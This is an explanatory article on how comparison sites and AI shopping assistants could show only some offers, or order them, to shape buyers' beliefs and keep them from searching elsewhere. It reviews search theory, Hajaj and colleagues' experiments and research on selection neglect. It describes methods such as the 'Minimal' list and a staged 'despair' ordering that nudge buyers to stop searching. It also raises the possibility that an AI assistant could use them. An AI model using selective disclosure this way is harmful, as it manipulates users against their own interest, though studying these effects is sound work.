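# AI shopping assistants that show only some options: effects on buyers' beliefs, and regulation

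## What does showing only some options have to do with a buyer's beliefs?

A shopper who wants a printer, a flight or an insurance policy rarely sees every offer on the market. A website, or more recently an AI system, collects offers and shows her some of them. Selective disclosure means showing a buyer only some of the offers one knows of, without stating anything false. The buyer can choose from these offers and also use them to guess what the rest of the market looks like. That guess helps her decide whether to buy now or keep looking, so whoever chooses the list has some influence over when she stops. Economists have studied the decision to stop searching since 1961, under the name of search theory.

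### Who draws up the list

*Improving Comparison Shopping Agents' Competence through Selective Price Disclosure* (Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne, 2016) proposes that a price comparison site could keep a shopper from going to a competitor by hiding some of its prices. Comparison sites list several sellers' prices for a product. The paper cites a directory of more than 350 of them, and its examples from the time include PriceGrabber, Bizrate and Shopper. Shoppers mostly use these sites for free, while sellers pay, commonly a fixed fee for each visitor a site sends them. Each site covers only a small part of the sellers, and in the paper's check of five sites, any two shared on average only about 12% of their results. A careful shopper therefore has reason to visit a second site, and the first site loses money when she does.

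An AI shopping assistant is a conversational AI system that suggests products and leaves the choice to the user. ChatGPT has had a shopping research tool since November 2025. The user describes a need, such as a quiet cordless vacuum for a small apartment, and the tool asks questions, searches the web and writes a buying guide, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). Amazon launched Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It produces buying guides and side-by-side comparisons from the store's main search bar, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon said more than 300 million customers used Rufus, its earlier assistant, in 2025.

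Some shopping assistants also act as buying agents, AI systems that select, and may purchase, a product for the user. Meta's Muse, for instance, can research products and buy them once the user approves. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the two roles by who selects the product, and notes that a single service can play both. Selective disclosure matters most when the user still chooses. In that case, the assistant displays a shortlist, a few options from the candidate set, which is everything its search found.

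### When to stop looking

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) used "search" to mean the canvassing a buyer must do to find the best price. He noted that identical goods sell at different prices. In February 1959, for example, 27 Chevrolet dealers in Chicago quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model. A buyer who takes the first quote may overpay, but every further quote has a search cost: the time, effort or money it takes to get it. Stigler thought this cost was mainly time.

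In his example, half the sellers ask $2 and the other half ask $3. A buyer who asks one seller pays $2.50 on average. If she asks two and takes the lower price, the average falls to $2.25, so the second quote saves 25 cents. A third saves 12.5 cents and a fourth about 6. The savings shrink, but asking takes roughly the same effort each time, so at some point another quote isn't worth the effort.

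The same reasoning works one step at a time, which is closer to how people shop. Suppose a buyer wants a printer, puts the cost of getting one more quote at $3, and knows that prices are spread evenly between $300 and $450. Her best price so far is $360. The next seller has a 40% chance of being cheaper, and a cheaper price would save her $30 on average, so one more quote is worth $12 and she keeps looking. If she finds a printer at $330, the chance of something cheaper drops to 20% and the average saving to $15. Another quote is then worth $3, the same as it costs, so she can stop.

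Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, set out the general form of this stopping rule. The buyer accepts any price below a reservation price R, which solves

c = ∫ F(p) dp, taken from 0 to R.

Here c is the search cost and F(p) is the share of sellers who ask p or less. The integral is the saving that a buyer whose best price so far is R expects from one more quote. When R is replaced by her actual best price, the integral gives what Hajaj and colleagues call the critical cost, the search cost at which she would be indifferent between stopping and looking further. For the printer buyer at $360, the critical cost is $12. Her actual search cost is $3, so she keeps looking.

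As long as nothing in the buyer's situation changes, her reservation price stays the same and she never regrets turning down an offer. In *Search*, a survey of the field, McMillan and Rothschild (1994) write that her reservation price can change if the cost of searching changes, or if the distribution of prices or her estimate of it changes.

### Learning the market from the prices on show

Unlike the printer buyer, real buyers seldom know how prices are spread. Stigler recognized that someone who enters a wholly new market has no idea how much prices vary, and so can't tell how long to look. He left that problem "for others to explore". Rothschild took it up thirteen years later, calling it "absurd" to suppose that consumers know the price distributions they face.

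Rothschild's buyer starts with a rough idea of the distribution of prices and revises it after each price she sees, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Each price is therefore both an offer and evidence about what other stores charge. High prices discourage her, so she generally becomes willing to accept prices she would have refused at the start. Rothschild proved that there is a number of stores by which any buyer has either bought or become so discouraged that she will accept whatever the next store charges.

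An intermediary can influence when a buyer stops searching if she learns about the market from the prices on its page, because it can choose which prices she sees. It has this influence even though it cannot change the market and may have little power over how hard it is for her to search further.

A made-up example shows how far that can go. Suppose the printer buyer thinks two kinds of market are equally likely. In a clustered market, half the sellers ask $300 and half ask $340. In a scattered market, a quarter of the sellers ask each of $260, $300, $340 and $380. A comparison site has found four offers, at $300, $340, $340 and $380.

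If the site shows all four offers, she can tell from the $380 offer that the market is scattered, because no seller in a clustered market asks that much. In a scattered market, one more quote has a one-in-four chance of being $260, which would save her $40. Another search is therefore worth $10 on average and costs $3, so she leaves to look elsewhere.

If the site drops the $380 offer, she sees $300, $340 and $340. Those three prices are eight times as likely in a clustered market as in a scattered one, so she puts the chance of a scattered market at one in nine. One more quote is now worth about $1.11 to her, so she stops searching and buys at $300.

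The cheapest offer is the same on both lists, and every price on them is true. The missing offer was the most expensive of the four, and she would never have chosen it. Yet leaving it out cut her critical cost from $10 to $1.11. This drop is the belief effect, the change in how likely a buyer thinks she is to find a better offer elsewhere, caused by which offers she sees. An intermediary that wants her to stop searching will choose a subset that makes better offers elsewhere seem unlikely. The integral in the formula runs only up to the best price she has found, so the subset must make her think that few sellers charge less than that.

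Two simplifications in the example need a word. The buyer treats the three prices as a random sample, as if nobody had picked them. Economists call that selection neglect, and a suspicious buyer might reason differently. She also looks only one quote ahead. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, works out the fuller calculation for someone going down a single ranked page, where each item inspected is both a possible choice and a lesson about the items below it. Ma's user stops when her best find stands out far enough from what she has come to expect of the page. (Counting the value of such lessons does not change either of the printer buyer's decisions.)

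### When a subset sends the buyer away

Leaving offers out can also make a buyer keep searching when the full list would have made her stop. Suppose the site had found one printer at $300 and three at $340. The full list is strong evidence of a clustered market, so one more quote is worth only about 59 cents to her, and she stops searching. If the site shows her only the $300 offer, she learns little and still gives a scattered market one chance in three. Another quote is then worth $3.33 to her, so she looks elsewhere, and the site loses a customer it would have kept by showing all four offers.

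A good offer can have the same result. Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014), in *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search*, study buyers who do not know the sellers' costs. These buyers infer from a fairly low price that costs are probably low and the next seller may well be cheaper still, and from a high price that costs are probably high everywhere, so there is little point in searching further. Under some conditions, buyers in the model accept a higher price at the first shop but reject a lower one and keep searching. An intermediary that wants to keep its visitors therefore needs to know what a given list leads people to expect, and cannot rely on a simple rule such as "show less" or "show only bargains".

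### Do shoppers learn as they go?

All of this assumes that people revise their expectations while they shop and act on the revised expectations. The evidence is mixed. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Hodgson and Lewis, 2020) examines records of people searching online for digital cameras. The searchers gradually closed in on the kind of camera they eventually bought, and after looking at a rarely purchased model, they tended to make a bigger jump to a different kind of camera. We would expect this if seeing one camera changed their view of similar ones they had not yet seen.

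De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2009), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search using Data on Web Browsing*, reached a less favourable result using a large set of browsing and purchase records. Even after allowing for buyers who learn about prices, they found that behaviour fitted non-sequential search, in which the buyer decides beforehand how many shops to visit, better than step-by-step search. A buyer who has decided to check three sites will check all three whatever the first one shows her, so the belief effect cannot change how many she visits. Janssen and colleagues answer part of this objection. Buyers sometimes returned to a shop before they had tried all the others, which had counted as evidence against step-by-step search, but buyers who learn can also do this in Janssen and colleagues' model. The dispute concerns people visiting ordinary web shops, and it leaves open how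 they behave after a single answer from an assistant.

A log of how far people scrolled also does not show why someone stopped early. Ma distinguishes a user who finds something excellent at once, a user who is so disappointed by the first item that she gives up on the page, and a user who had decided before the page loaded to look only at the top item. A record of purchases separates the people who chose something from those who gave up, but it still does not show what buyers believed about the offers they never saw.

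### Four reasons for a short list

Most short lists have innocent explanations, most often that reading about products takes time and effort. Guo and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which larger sets of recommendations reduced purchases, partly because fewer people began to search. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models an assistant designed only to benefit the user. The assistant still limits its list, because each added product raises the chance of a good match but also the work of comparing. In one worked case, with products that differ along 15 dimensions, the best length is 15 items.

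A list may also be short because the user has said what she wants. If she asks for a printer that costs no more than $350 and prints double-sided, she wants the assistant to leave out the many printers that don't qualify. In Dong and colleagues' model, the assistant offers several products mainly to cover preferences the user didn't state. When it can offer only one, its best choice is to match the user's message exactly.

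An intermediary may also leave products off the list, or place them low on it, because it earns less on them. Steering means arranging or describing options so that users pick the ones that earn the intermediary more. OpenAI denies doing this. *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that ChatGPT selects its product results independently, and that they are not ads and are not influenced by OpenAI's partnerships.

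The remaining reason for showing only some options is to shape what the buyer believes about the offers she cannot see, so that she stops looking. This is different from steering, where the intermediary tries to influence which of the available products she picks. An intermediary that earns the same on every sale has no reason to steer, but it still gains if she does not go to a competitor.

One list can serve several of these purposes at once. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) shows how two of them combine when a platform hides nothing and chooses only which of two products a buyer sees first. The top position steers the buyer because going on to the other product takes extra effort. It also gives her information if she understands how the platform assigns it. If she is moderately hopeful about the more profitable product, seeing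 it in the top position raises her estimate of how well it fits her, and she is more willing to buy it immediately. If she is doubtful, the platform earns more by assigning the top position in a way that lowers her estimate of whichever product is there, so that she goes on to the second.

Showing only some options can also change a buyer's beliefs without anyone intending it. The site in the printer example could have dropped the $380 offer to save space on a phone screen, or because a buyer looking for a cheap printer has no use for the most expensive one. Her estimate of the market would have shifted just as much.

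## How did the original study get buyers to stop searching by hiding prices?

The printer buyer had only two possible markets in mind, and one price was enough to tell them apart. A real comparison site may list thirty prices for a printer, and its visitors have no such simple theory of the market. Hajaj and colleagues looked for a way to choose which prices to show in this case. They modelled the buyer's decision to stop searching, wrote programs to find lists that would make a fully rational buyer more likely to stop, and then tested the lists on people. The lists that did best in the model had no detectable effect on people, but choosing prices by a cruder rule did make people more likely to stop.

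### The site and the buyer

In the model, sellers pay the site whenever a buyer it sent them makes a purchase. The buyer compares offers only on price, and she tries to minimize the total of price and search cost. When she stops searching, she buys through whichever site showed her the lowest price.

At first, the buyer knows nothing about how prices for this product are distributed, and she assumes the listed prices are a fair sample. From past shopping, she knows roughly how many prices a site tends to show. All sites look alike to her before she visits them, because their prices come from the same market and no site reliably has longer lists than the others. Hajaj and colleagues checked the assumption about length by collecting listings for ten products from five sites, and found that no site consistently listed the most sellers. For example, PriceGrabber had 24 sellers of an HP printer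 and Nextag had 13, but for a Sharp television Nextag had 16 and PriceGrabber had 10.

A site gains most by stopping a buyer who has not yet been anywhere else. It gets the sale if she stops there, but if she visits one more site, either is equally likely to have the lowest price, so the first site's chance of a sale drops to one half. The fourth site she visits gains much less by keeping her from a fifth, because its chance rises only from one in five to one in four. Hajaj and colleagues cite an industry report in which British buyers of motor insurance visited an average of 2.14 comparison sites in 2009, so a site will often be the first a buyer visits.

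Some buyers who leave would have come back, so each extra buyer who stops adds less than one sale on average. In *Search More, Disclose Less*, an earlier version of the study, Hajaj, Hazon and colleagues (2013) calculate that if ten more visitors in every hundred stop at the first site, it gains between five and ten sales.

### What another visit is worth

The buyer's decision depends on the lowest price she has found, q, the number of prices she expects the next site to show from sellers she hasn't already seen, N, and how she thinks prices are distributed. F(y) is now the share of sellers she believes ask y or less, and this belief may be wrong. The density f(y) describes how concentrated she thinks prices are near y.

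Each new price is above y with probability 1 − F(y), so all N are above it with probability (1 − F(y))^N. The lowest of them is therefore y or less with probability

F_N(y) = 1 − (1 − F(y))^N,

and differentiating this gives the density of the lowest new price:

f_N(y) = N f(y) (1 − F(y))^(N−1).

If the lowest new price y is below q, she saves q − y. Otherwise she saves nothing. Her average saving from one more visit is the critical cost:

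c_critical = ∫ (q − y) f_N(y) dy, taken from 0 to q.

She stops if her search cost is at least this large. Integration by parts turns the formula into a simpler one,

c_critical = ∫ F_N(y) dy, taken from 0 to q,

because q − y is zero at the upper limit and F_N(y) is zero at the lower one. When N is 1, this is the integral from Rothschild's stopping rule with her best price in place of R.

A comparison site returns many prices at once, so a visit is worth far more to a buyer than a single quote. Suppose she believes only 5% of sellers charge less than the price q. A single quote then has a 5% chance of being lower than q, while a page of 18 new prices has a 60% chance of including at least one that is.

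A site that wants to lower the critical cost cannot change N, which depends on the next site. It can lower q by asking more sellers, but this takes computing resources and the improvements get smaller as it asks more. Changing the buyer's belief about F takes almost no resources, because she infers F from the list.

Hajaj and colleagues require the list to include the lowest price the site has found, because a buyer who visits any other site will compare the two sites on that price alone. Hiding it would reduce the critical cost in some unusual cases, such as when the lowest price is $297 and the other seventeen are spread evenly between $298 and $306. It would not have done so for any of the real price lists they collected.

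The list must also contain a minimum number of prices. A site that showed only two or three would look unreliable and give the buyer too little information. The study suggests a minimum not far below the length of an ordinary list, and used ten in its tests.

### Seven prices

As a smaller example of the formula, suppose a site has found seven offers, at $100, $110 and so on up to $160. The buyer fits a normal curve to whatever prices she sees, and she expects one new price from the next site.

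Prices on the full list average $130, with a standard deviation of $20. On a normal curve with those values, the chance that the next price is below $100 is about 6.7%. A price below $100 would save her about $8.80 on average, so another visit is worth about 59 cents.

If the site shows only the three cheapest offers, their average is $110 and their standard deviation is about $8.20, so a buyer would value another visit at about 44 cents. A buyer with a search cost of 50 cents would keep searching after seeing all seven prices but stops after seeing three. Based on all seven prices, another visit was worth 59 cents, so by stopping she gives up about 9 cents after subtracting the search cost.

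The short list raises her estimate of the chance of a cheaper offer from 6.7% to 11%, because the average is now closer to $100. But the prices are so close together that she expects a cheaper offer to save her just under $4, and this smaller expected saving is the belief effect in this example.

The result also depends on how she measures the spread. The figures above divide the squared deviations by the number of prices, n. Statisticians working from a sample usually divide by n − 1, which widens the estimated spread, especially for short lists. When she expects one new price, dividing by n − 1 reverses the result, and the short list makes her very slightly keener to look further. When she expects 18, the number Hajaj and colleagues used for a printer, the short list lowers the value of another visit whichever divisor she uses.

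| New prices expected | Spread computed with | Value of another visit, all seven prices shown | Value of another visit, three cheapest shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | $0.59 | $0.44 |
| 1 | n − 1 | $0.81 | $0.83 |
| 18 | n | $8.00 | $5.10 |
| 18 | n − 1 | $10.40 | $8.30 |

Hajaj and colleagues write that their methods assume nothing about how the buyer forms her beliefs. But a site needs such an assumption to calculate a critical cost, and in a close case a wrong one can send buyers away.

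### Searching for the most discouraging list

If a site has 30 prices and must show at least ten, it can choose among about 530 million lists that include the lowest price. The authors' program needed about 0.74 seconds to evaluate each list, so trying them all would have taken more than twelve years. The authors proposed two shortcuts for the case where buyers are rational.

The Monte Carlo method tries lists at random. For each one, it picks a length, fills the list with the lowest price and a random selection of the others, and calculates the critical cost. When the buyer needs an answer, it returns the list with the lowest critical cost so far.

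The Interval method considers only lists made up of the lowest price and an unbroken run of neighbouring prices, such as the eighth cheapest to the twentieth. With 30 prices there are 231 such lists, and it tries every one.

The study uses runs because of how the simulated buyer estimates the market. She places a small bell curve over each listed price and adds the curves together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The sum extends below q, the cheapest listed price, which is why she hopes for a better offer. If most of the listed prices cluster well above q, most of the weight in her estimate does too, and very little falls below q.

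To test both methods, Hajaj and colleagues fitted a curve to real listings for each product and took 30 prices from it, spaced so that the probability between neighbouring prices was equal. They set N for the printer at 18 by taking the average of 20.6 sellers per site and reducing it by 12% to account for the overlap between sites.

Both methods brought the critical cost well below that of the full list. Interval's critical cost was on average 7.78% lower than Monte Carlo's, even after Monte Carlo had sampled 100,000 lists. The lists that worked were tight runs of neighbouring prices, which random draws seldom produce.

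A site with more prices to choose from could discourage the buyer further. Starting from 20 prices, the critical cost was 1.55 with Interval and 1.89 with Monte Carlo, presumably in dollars, as the prices are. Starting from 40, it fell to 1.29 and 1.64. The pattern was similar when the simulated buyer instead chose the best-fitting of 17 standard families of curves.

Neither program was ready for a live site. Hajaj and colleagues wanted an answer within seconds or milliseconds, but Interval took almost three minutes to go through its 231 lists. Better code could probably make it fast enough. The bigger limitation is that the simulated buyer decides by the same formula that the programs were minimizing. The simulations show that a program can find lists that discourage the simulated buyer from searching, but only an experiment could show whether people respond to them.

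### Trying the lists on people

Hajaj and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant saw a page that imitated a comparison site, with prices for a product in ascending order, and received a bonus of 8 cents. She could keep the bonus, which counted as stopping the search, or give it up to see N more prices. If one of those prices was below the lowest on the page, she would receive the difference as a new bonus.

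The 8 cents stood for the cost of visiting another site. Thirty engineering students had taken an average of 60.9 seconds to find a printer's lowest price on PriceGrabber, and a minute of a Mechanical Turk worker's time was worth about 8 cents at the going rate of $4.80 an hour. The four products were a keyboard and mouse set, a printer, a monitor and a camera.

The first experiment varied only the length of the list, from 5 prices to 50, without selectively hiding any. For each product, every list had the same lowest price and represented the same spread of prices. As the lists grew from 5 to 30 prices, more people stopped searching. The difference between 10 and 30 prices was statistically significant for all four products, with p-values from 0.0114 to 0.0467. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if list length had no effect, and researchers conventionally call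 a result significant below 0.05.) For two of the products, fewer people stopped with 40 prices than with 30. The authors point to earlier research in which shoppers with too many options chose less carefully.

Buyers who stop searching more readily after seeing a long list could be reasoning quite well, because a longer list is better evidence that its lowest price is hard to beat. If all the prices are random draws from one market, and a buyer has seen 10 of them, a page of 18 new prices has a 64% chance of including a price lower than any she has seen. If she has seen 30, the chance is only 37.5%. Hajaj and colleagues treat the influence of list length as peculiar to humans, because a rational buyer in their model looks only at the lowest price and the estimated spread.

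This is a problem for a site that wants to hide prices, because every price it removes also shortens the list. In the next experiment, the site started with 30 prices, the length that had done best, and used Interval or Monte Carlo to choose which to show. Neither method significantly increased stopping for any product. Requiring them to show exactly 10 or 20 prices did not consistently improve the results.

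Hajaj and colleagues suspect that Interval failed because it leaves one low price far below the others. Buyers may infer that the site has missed similar prices and that another site might have them. The random lists from Monte Carlo may be too irregular for people to make sense of.

They therefore tried a method called Minimal, which shows the cheapest prices without skipping any and uses the critical cost only to decide how many to show. The three cheapest offers in the seven-price example are one such list. With 30 prices, there are only 21 lists to try. For the simulated buyer, Minimal can never do better than Interval, which includes all the same lists and more, and it did clearly worse for the printer.

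For all four products, people stopped searching more often with Minimal than when they saw all 30 prices (p = 0.0355 for the keyboard and mouse set, 0.0288 for the printer, 0.011 for the monitor and 0.0168 for the camera). Hajaj and colleagues think closely packed prices convince people that lower ones are rare or would take a lot of effort to find.

Four gains together are more convincing than any one alone. Still, the authors devised Minimal after two other methods had failed, tested it on the same four products, and report no correction for multiple comparisons. When they required Minimal to show exactly 10 or 20 prices, the gain was no longer consistent. This counts slightly against their explanation, since the ten cheapest prices are closer together than any longer list of the cheapest prices. Perhaps the short list led people to search further, which cancelled the benefit.

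It is hard to say how large the gain was because the authors report the stopping rates only in a bar chart. The chart in the 2013 paper by Hajaj and colleagues also shows Minimal ahead for all four products, but without p-values.

The sample page in the study also shows the line "Number of prices found: 20". If the shortened lists had a similar line, participants read a count that was too low, and part of the gain could come from a false statement rather than from selective disclosure.

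In the printer simulations, even the most discouraging lists left a critical cost of more than a dollar, while participants who kept searching lost only an 8-cent bonus. A participant who reasoned like the simulated buyer would therefore have given up the bonus whichever list she saw. Yet enough people kept it for the choice of list to make a difference. At least for the printer, the formula that picked the lists does not explain why they stopped searching. They may have preferred a sure 8 cents, doubted that the new prices would be any better, or not thought very hard about so small a sum.

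If the simulated estimate is right, anyone who stopped searching for printer prices gave up an expected gain of a dollar or more to keep 8 cents. Hajaj and colleagues counted the buyers who stopped, which is what matters to the site, but did not measure how much worse off hidden prices left them.

### Buyers who have already seen another site

A buyer who arrives from another site judges the market by the prices she saw there as well as by the new list. In simulations of this case, Interval still reduced the critical cost, but Monte Carlo increased it, because the site had chosen a list that would discourage a buyer who had seen no other prices. Combined with the prices from the first site, the same list could make the market look more promising.

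Hajaj and colleagues recruited 140 new participants for the test with people. Each saw a page of prices from one site, and then either the full list or the Minimal list from a second site. The Minimal list again increased stopping for all four products (p = 0.0439, 0.0420, 0.0415 and 0.0497).

Four results this close to the 0.05 threshold are a reason for caution. If an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, its p-value will fall between 0.04 and 0.05 only about 4% of the time, but all four p-values here fell in that range. This may have an innocent explanation, since the four results were not independent (the same people could judge several products) and only certain p-values are possible with groups of this size.

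Hajaj and colleagues write in the 2013 paper that between 40 and 101 people took part in each setting "in order to obtain the appropriate statistical significance". They may only mean that they planned for large enough groups. But if they kept recruiting until a result became significant, the p-values would tend to fall just under 0.05 and would overstate the evidence. The second-site result needs to be repeated with a sample size fixed in advance.

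None of these stopping experiments seems to have been independently replicated. The nearest outside work is *Bias and Size Effects of Price-Comparison Platforms* (García-Gallego, Georgantzís and colleagues, 2017), an experiment on platforms that list only a small or non-random sample of sellers. It examined how such platforms affect the prices sellers charge, but did not test whether buyers stop searching.

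A replication could also ask participants what they believe. Hajaj and colleagues did not, so their explanation of why Minimal works is a guess about beliefs based only on choices. *The Importance of Price Beliefs in Consumer Search* describes an online experiment in which participants from a nationally representative panel stated what prices they expected before and after each search. Their initial expectations differed widely. Participants changed their expectations after seeing new prices, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. Both findings suggest that a list changes beliefs less than the model predicts, because many buyers already have some idea of the price and hold on to it.

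### The same prices in a different order

The same researchers got a larger effect when they showed participants every price. In *Ordering Effects and Belief Adjustment in the Use of Comparison Shopping Agents* (2014), Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne added the prices to the page one at a time, a second apart. The page kept them sorted with the cheapest on top, so only the order of arrival varied.

The first prices shown were fairly low, but not the lowest. They alternated between cheaper and more expensive and gradually converged, to give the participant an idea of the normal price. Then the best prices appeared, one after every two somewhat higher ones, as if they were hard to find. The most expensive half of the list came last, in a phase the paper calls "despair". By then the participant had seen price after price that was no better than the best one, which could make trying another site seem pointless.

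Across five products, the arranged order raised the stopping rate by an average of 78% relative to showing the whole list at once, and the difference was significant at the 0.01 level for every product. For a keyboard and mouse set, 30.26% of people who saw the whole list at once stopped searching, compared with 59.62% of those who saw the arranged order. People who saw the prices one by one in random order stopped about as often as those who saw the whole list at once, so showing prices one by one does not by itself explain the increase. For a GPS navigator, 45.35% stopped with the random order and 62.50% with the arranged one.

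The experiment had 266 participants, and its results are much clearer than those for hidden prices. They support the general idea that a site can influence when people stop searching without changing its lowest price. But the arranged order gives the impression that prices appear as the site finds them, when the site has had them all from the start. Hiding prices need not create this impression. In a follow-up, *Enhancing comparison shopping agents through ordering and gradual information disclosure*, Hajaj, Hazon and Sarne (2016) found that every component of the method was essential to its success.

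### Hiding the best offer to keep people searching

So far, we have considered a site that earns money when the buyer stops searching and buys. A platform funded by advertising earns more the longer she searches, so it may have an incentive to hide the good offers. *Advanced Service Schemes for a Self-Interested Information Platform* (Hajaj, Sarne and Perets, 2014) gives a small example with prices from 0 to 1.

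One seller gives the product away a quarter of the time and otherwise charges 1. Each other seller's price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer has to contact a seller to learn its price, at a cost of 0.02 each time, and the platform earns 0.01 in advertising for each seller she contacts. If the platform lists everyone, she tries the unusual seller first and contacts 4.75 sellers on average. If it leaves that seller out, the average rises to 5. The platform's average income then rises from 0.0475 to 0.05, so it hides the seller she would most like to try. The average total she spends on the product and on contacting sellers rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

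In this example the buyer knows how each seller's prices vary, so the platform profits by removing a good option, not by changing her beliefs about the market. Hajaj and Sarne (2014), in *Strategic information platforms*, show that a platform can gain by leaving out offers under several common ways of charging for its service. They also show that buyers can be better off paying for a platform than using a free one funded by advertising, because the paid platform may list better offers. *Selective opportunity disclosure at the service of strategic information platforms* (2017) extends the analysis to mixed schemes, such as a subscription plus a fee per click.

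## Does the effect survive if buyers know that options are being withheld?

Hiding prices can still be profitable when buyers know about it, although the original model doesn't show this. Hajaj and colleagues call the model's buyer fully rational, but while she calculates without error, she never considers why some prices might be missing. Economists commonly object that a buyer who knows somebody chose what she sees should allow for it, and that hiding prices may then stop being profitable. This objection is weaker than it looks for price lists, because many people make no such allowance even when they know exactly how the selection works, and in some markets hiding prices is profitable even against buyers who allow for it perfectly.

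### Why hiding should stop paying

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and economists now call it unravelling. Suppose inspectors grade restaurants from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common, and each owner chooses whether to hang the certificate in the window. Diners pay according to the grade they expect. If nobody shows a certificate, every restaurant earns what a 3 would earn, so owners with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing theirs. Diners then realize that a bare window means a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so owners with a 3 show theirs too. A bare window now means a 1 or a 2, so owners with a 2 show theirs as well. In the end, diners treat every bare window as a 1, and nobody gains by hiding a grade.

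The same reasoning can defeat the site's strategy in the printer example, where it dropped the $380 offer so that the buyer would not recognize a scattered market. Suppose she knows that the site always finds four offers. If the fourth had been another $300 or $340, the site would have shown it to make the market look more clustered. So when she sees only three offers, she can infer that the fourth was $380, and she leaves just as if she had seen it.

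This works only if the buyer knows that something is missing and understands why anyone would hide it. Disclosure must also be cheap, and the buyer must be able to check it. A comparison site can add a line to its list at almost no cost, and a buyer can check any listed price by clicking on it. But she can't check that the list is complete, and someone using a free website may never have wondered who pays for it.

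The most doubtful condition is that the buyer knows options are being withheld. The five sites that Hajaj and colleagues checked listed between 13 and 28 sellers for the same printer, so a buyer who is shown 13 sellers could be seeing all of a site's sellers or fewer than half of them.

The effect can survive even if the buyer reasons perfectly. Suppose that half of all sites find four printer offers and half find only three, and that a site with four hides the fourth only when it is $380. The buyer knows all this, but not which kind of site she is on. In a clustered market, only a site that found three offers would show her $300, $340 and $340, but in a scattered market either kind might. When she sees those prices, she calculates a one-in-five chance that the market is scattered, which makes another quote worth $2 to her. The quote would cost $3, so she stops searching. Hiding the $380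 offer still stops her as long as at least three in ten sites found only three offers.

### The wrong kind of suspicion

A diner who sees no certificate assumes the worst and eats elsewhere. If a shopper applies the same rule to a list from the Minimal method, which shows only the cheapest prices, she correctly assumes that the hidden offers are bad, since they are the expensive ones. But this gives her no reason to leave, because she wasn't going to buy them anyway. If the site has checked more sellers than she thought and they all charge more, its cheapest offer looks better to her than before.

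In the seven-price example, the site showed only its three cheapest offers, at $100, $110 and $120. Suppose all prices are random draws from one market. If a buyer believes the site found only three offers, she should expect the next price she finds elsewhere to have a one-in-four chance of being below $100. If she learns that these are the cheapest three of seven, that chance falls to one in eight, which should reassure her that $100 is a good price.

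The short list also hides how widely prices vary, which affects how much she would save if she found a cheaper offer. She now knows that four more prices lie at $120 or above, but not how far above. This raises her estimate of the typical price, so an offer below $100 seems less likely. It also raises her estimate of the spread, so offers far below $100 seem more plausible. Statisticians would commonly estimate both by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the normal curve that makes the evidence most probable. The table compares the result with the two earlier cases, when the buyer expects one new price from the next site.

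| What the buyer sees and knows | Estimated average | Estimated standard deviation | Chance of a price below $100 | Value of another visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven prices | $130 | $20 | 6.7% | $0.59 |
| Three prices, which she takes for a fair sample | $110 | $8.20 | 11% | $0.44 |
| Three prices, which she knows are the cheapest of seven | $123 | $14 | 5.2% | $0.30 |

A buyer who knows how the site selected the prices it shows is even less willing to look further than one who doesn't. With a search cost of 50 cents, both stop after seeing three prices.

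However, maximum likelihood tends to understate the spread when there are few prices. Another method matches the three prices to the average positions of the three lowest of seven random draws, and gives a standard deviation of about $20. Another visit is then worth about 85 cents, close to the 81 cents that the full list gives with the n − 1 divisor. The choice of method matters even more if she expects 18 new prices. Maximum likelihood then values another visit at about $4.40, compared with $8.00 for the full list, while the other method gives about $10.50, compared with $10.40. So a buyer who knows the selection rule can recover roughly the belief she would have had from the full list, but she needs a statistical method that few shoppers know.

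She would do better to ask which prices the site's operator would least like her to see, such as the $380 offer in the printer example.

### Do people think about what is missing?

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested people who knew how information would be withheld from them. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and withheld the others unless it needed them to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start, and could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate.

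In one round, a participant who first saw 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so her best guess was 70 for each, making the average of all six 110. Naively averaging the four visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was about 119. In a control group, the computer filled each gap with a 70, and the mean answer was just under 110. Across all eight rounds, people who had to think of the missing numbers themselves gave answers that were, on average, roughly halfway between the correct answer and the naive one.

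Very few participants made half of the correction. Of the 53% who followed a stable pattern from round to round, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers altogether. If shoppers divide in the same way, knowing about the selection would remove the belief effect for some and leave it unchanged for others, rather than weaken it slightly for everyone.

Enke concludes that participants often did not think of the missing numbers at all. The mathematics was not the main obstacle, since almost 80% of participants answered correctly when asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. In another version, the computer left numbers out at random, so participants had no bias to correct and only had to remember that the missing numbers averaged 100. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen.

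Two further results support this. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not on display reduced average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none. People who saw 150, 104, 148 and 114 also neglected the missing numbers more than people who saw 130 four times, although every missing number was 70 for both groups. A page of prices such as $309.99 and $327.45 is more like the first set. Enke found the same pattern in an earlier set of similar experiments, most of which had 15 numbers to average instead of six.

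Participants in these experiments estimated an average, but a shopper also needs to judge the spread of prices. The buyer in the seven-price example stops because she underestimates that spread. Enke cites psychologists who think people infer many properties of a population directly from a sample, but the experiments tested only the average.

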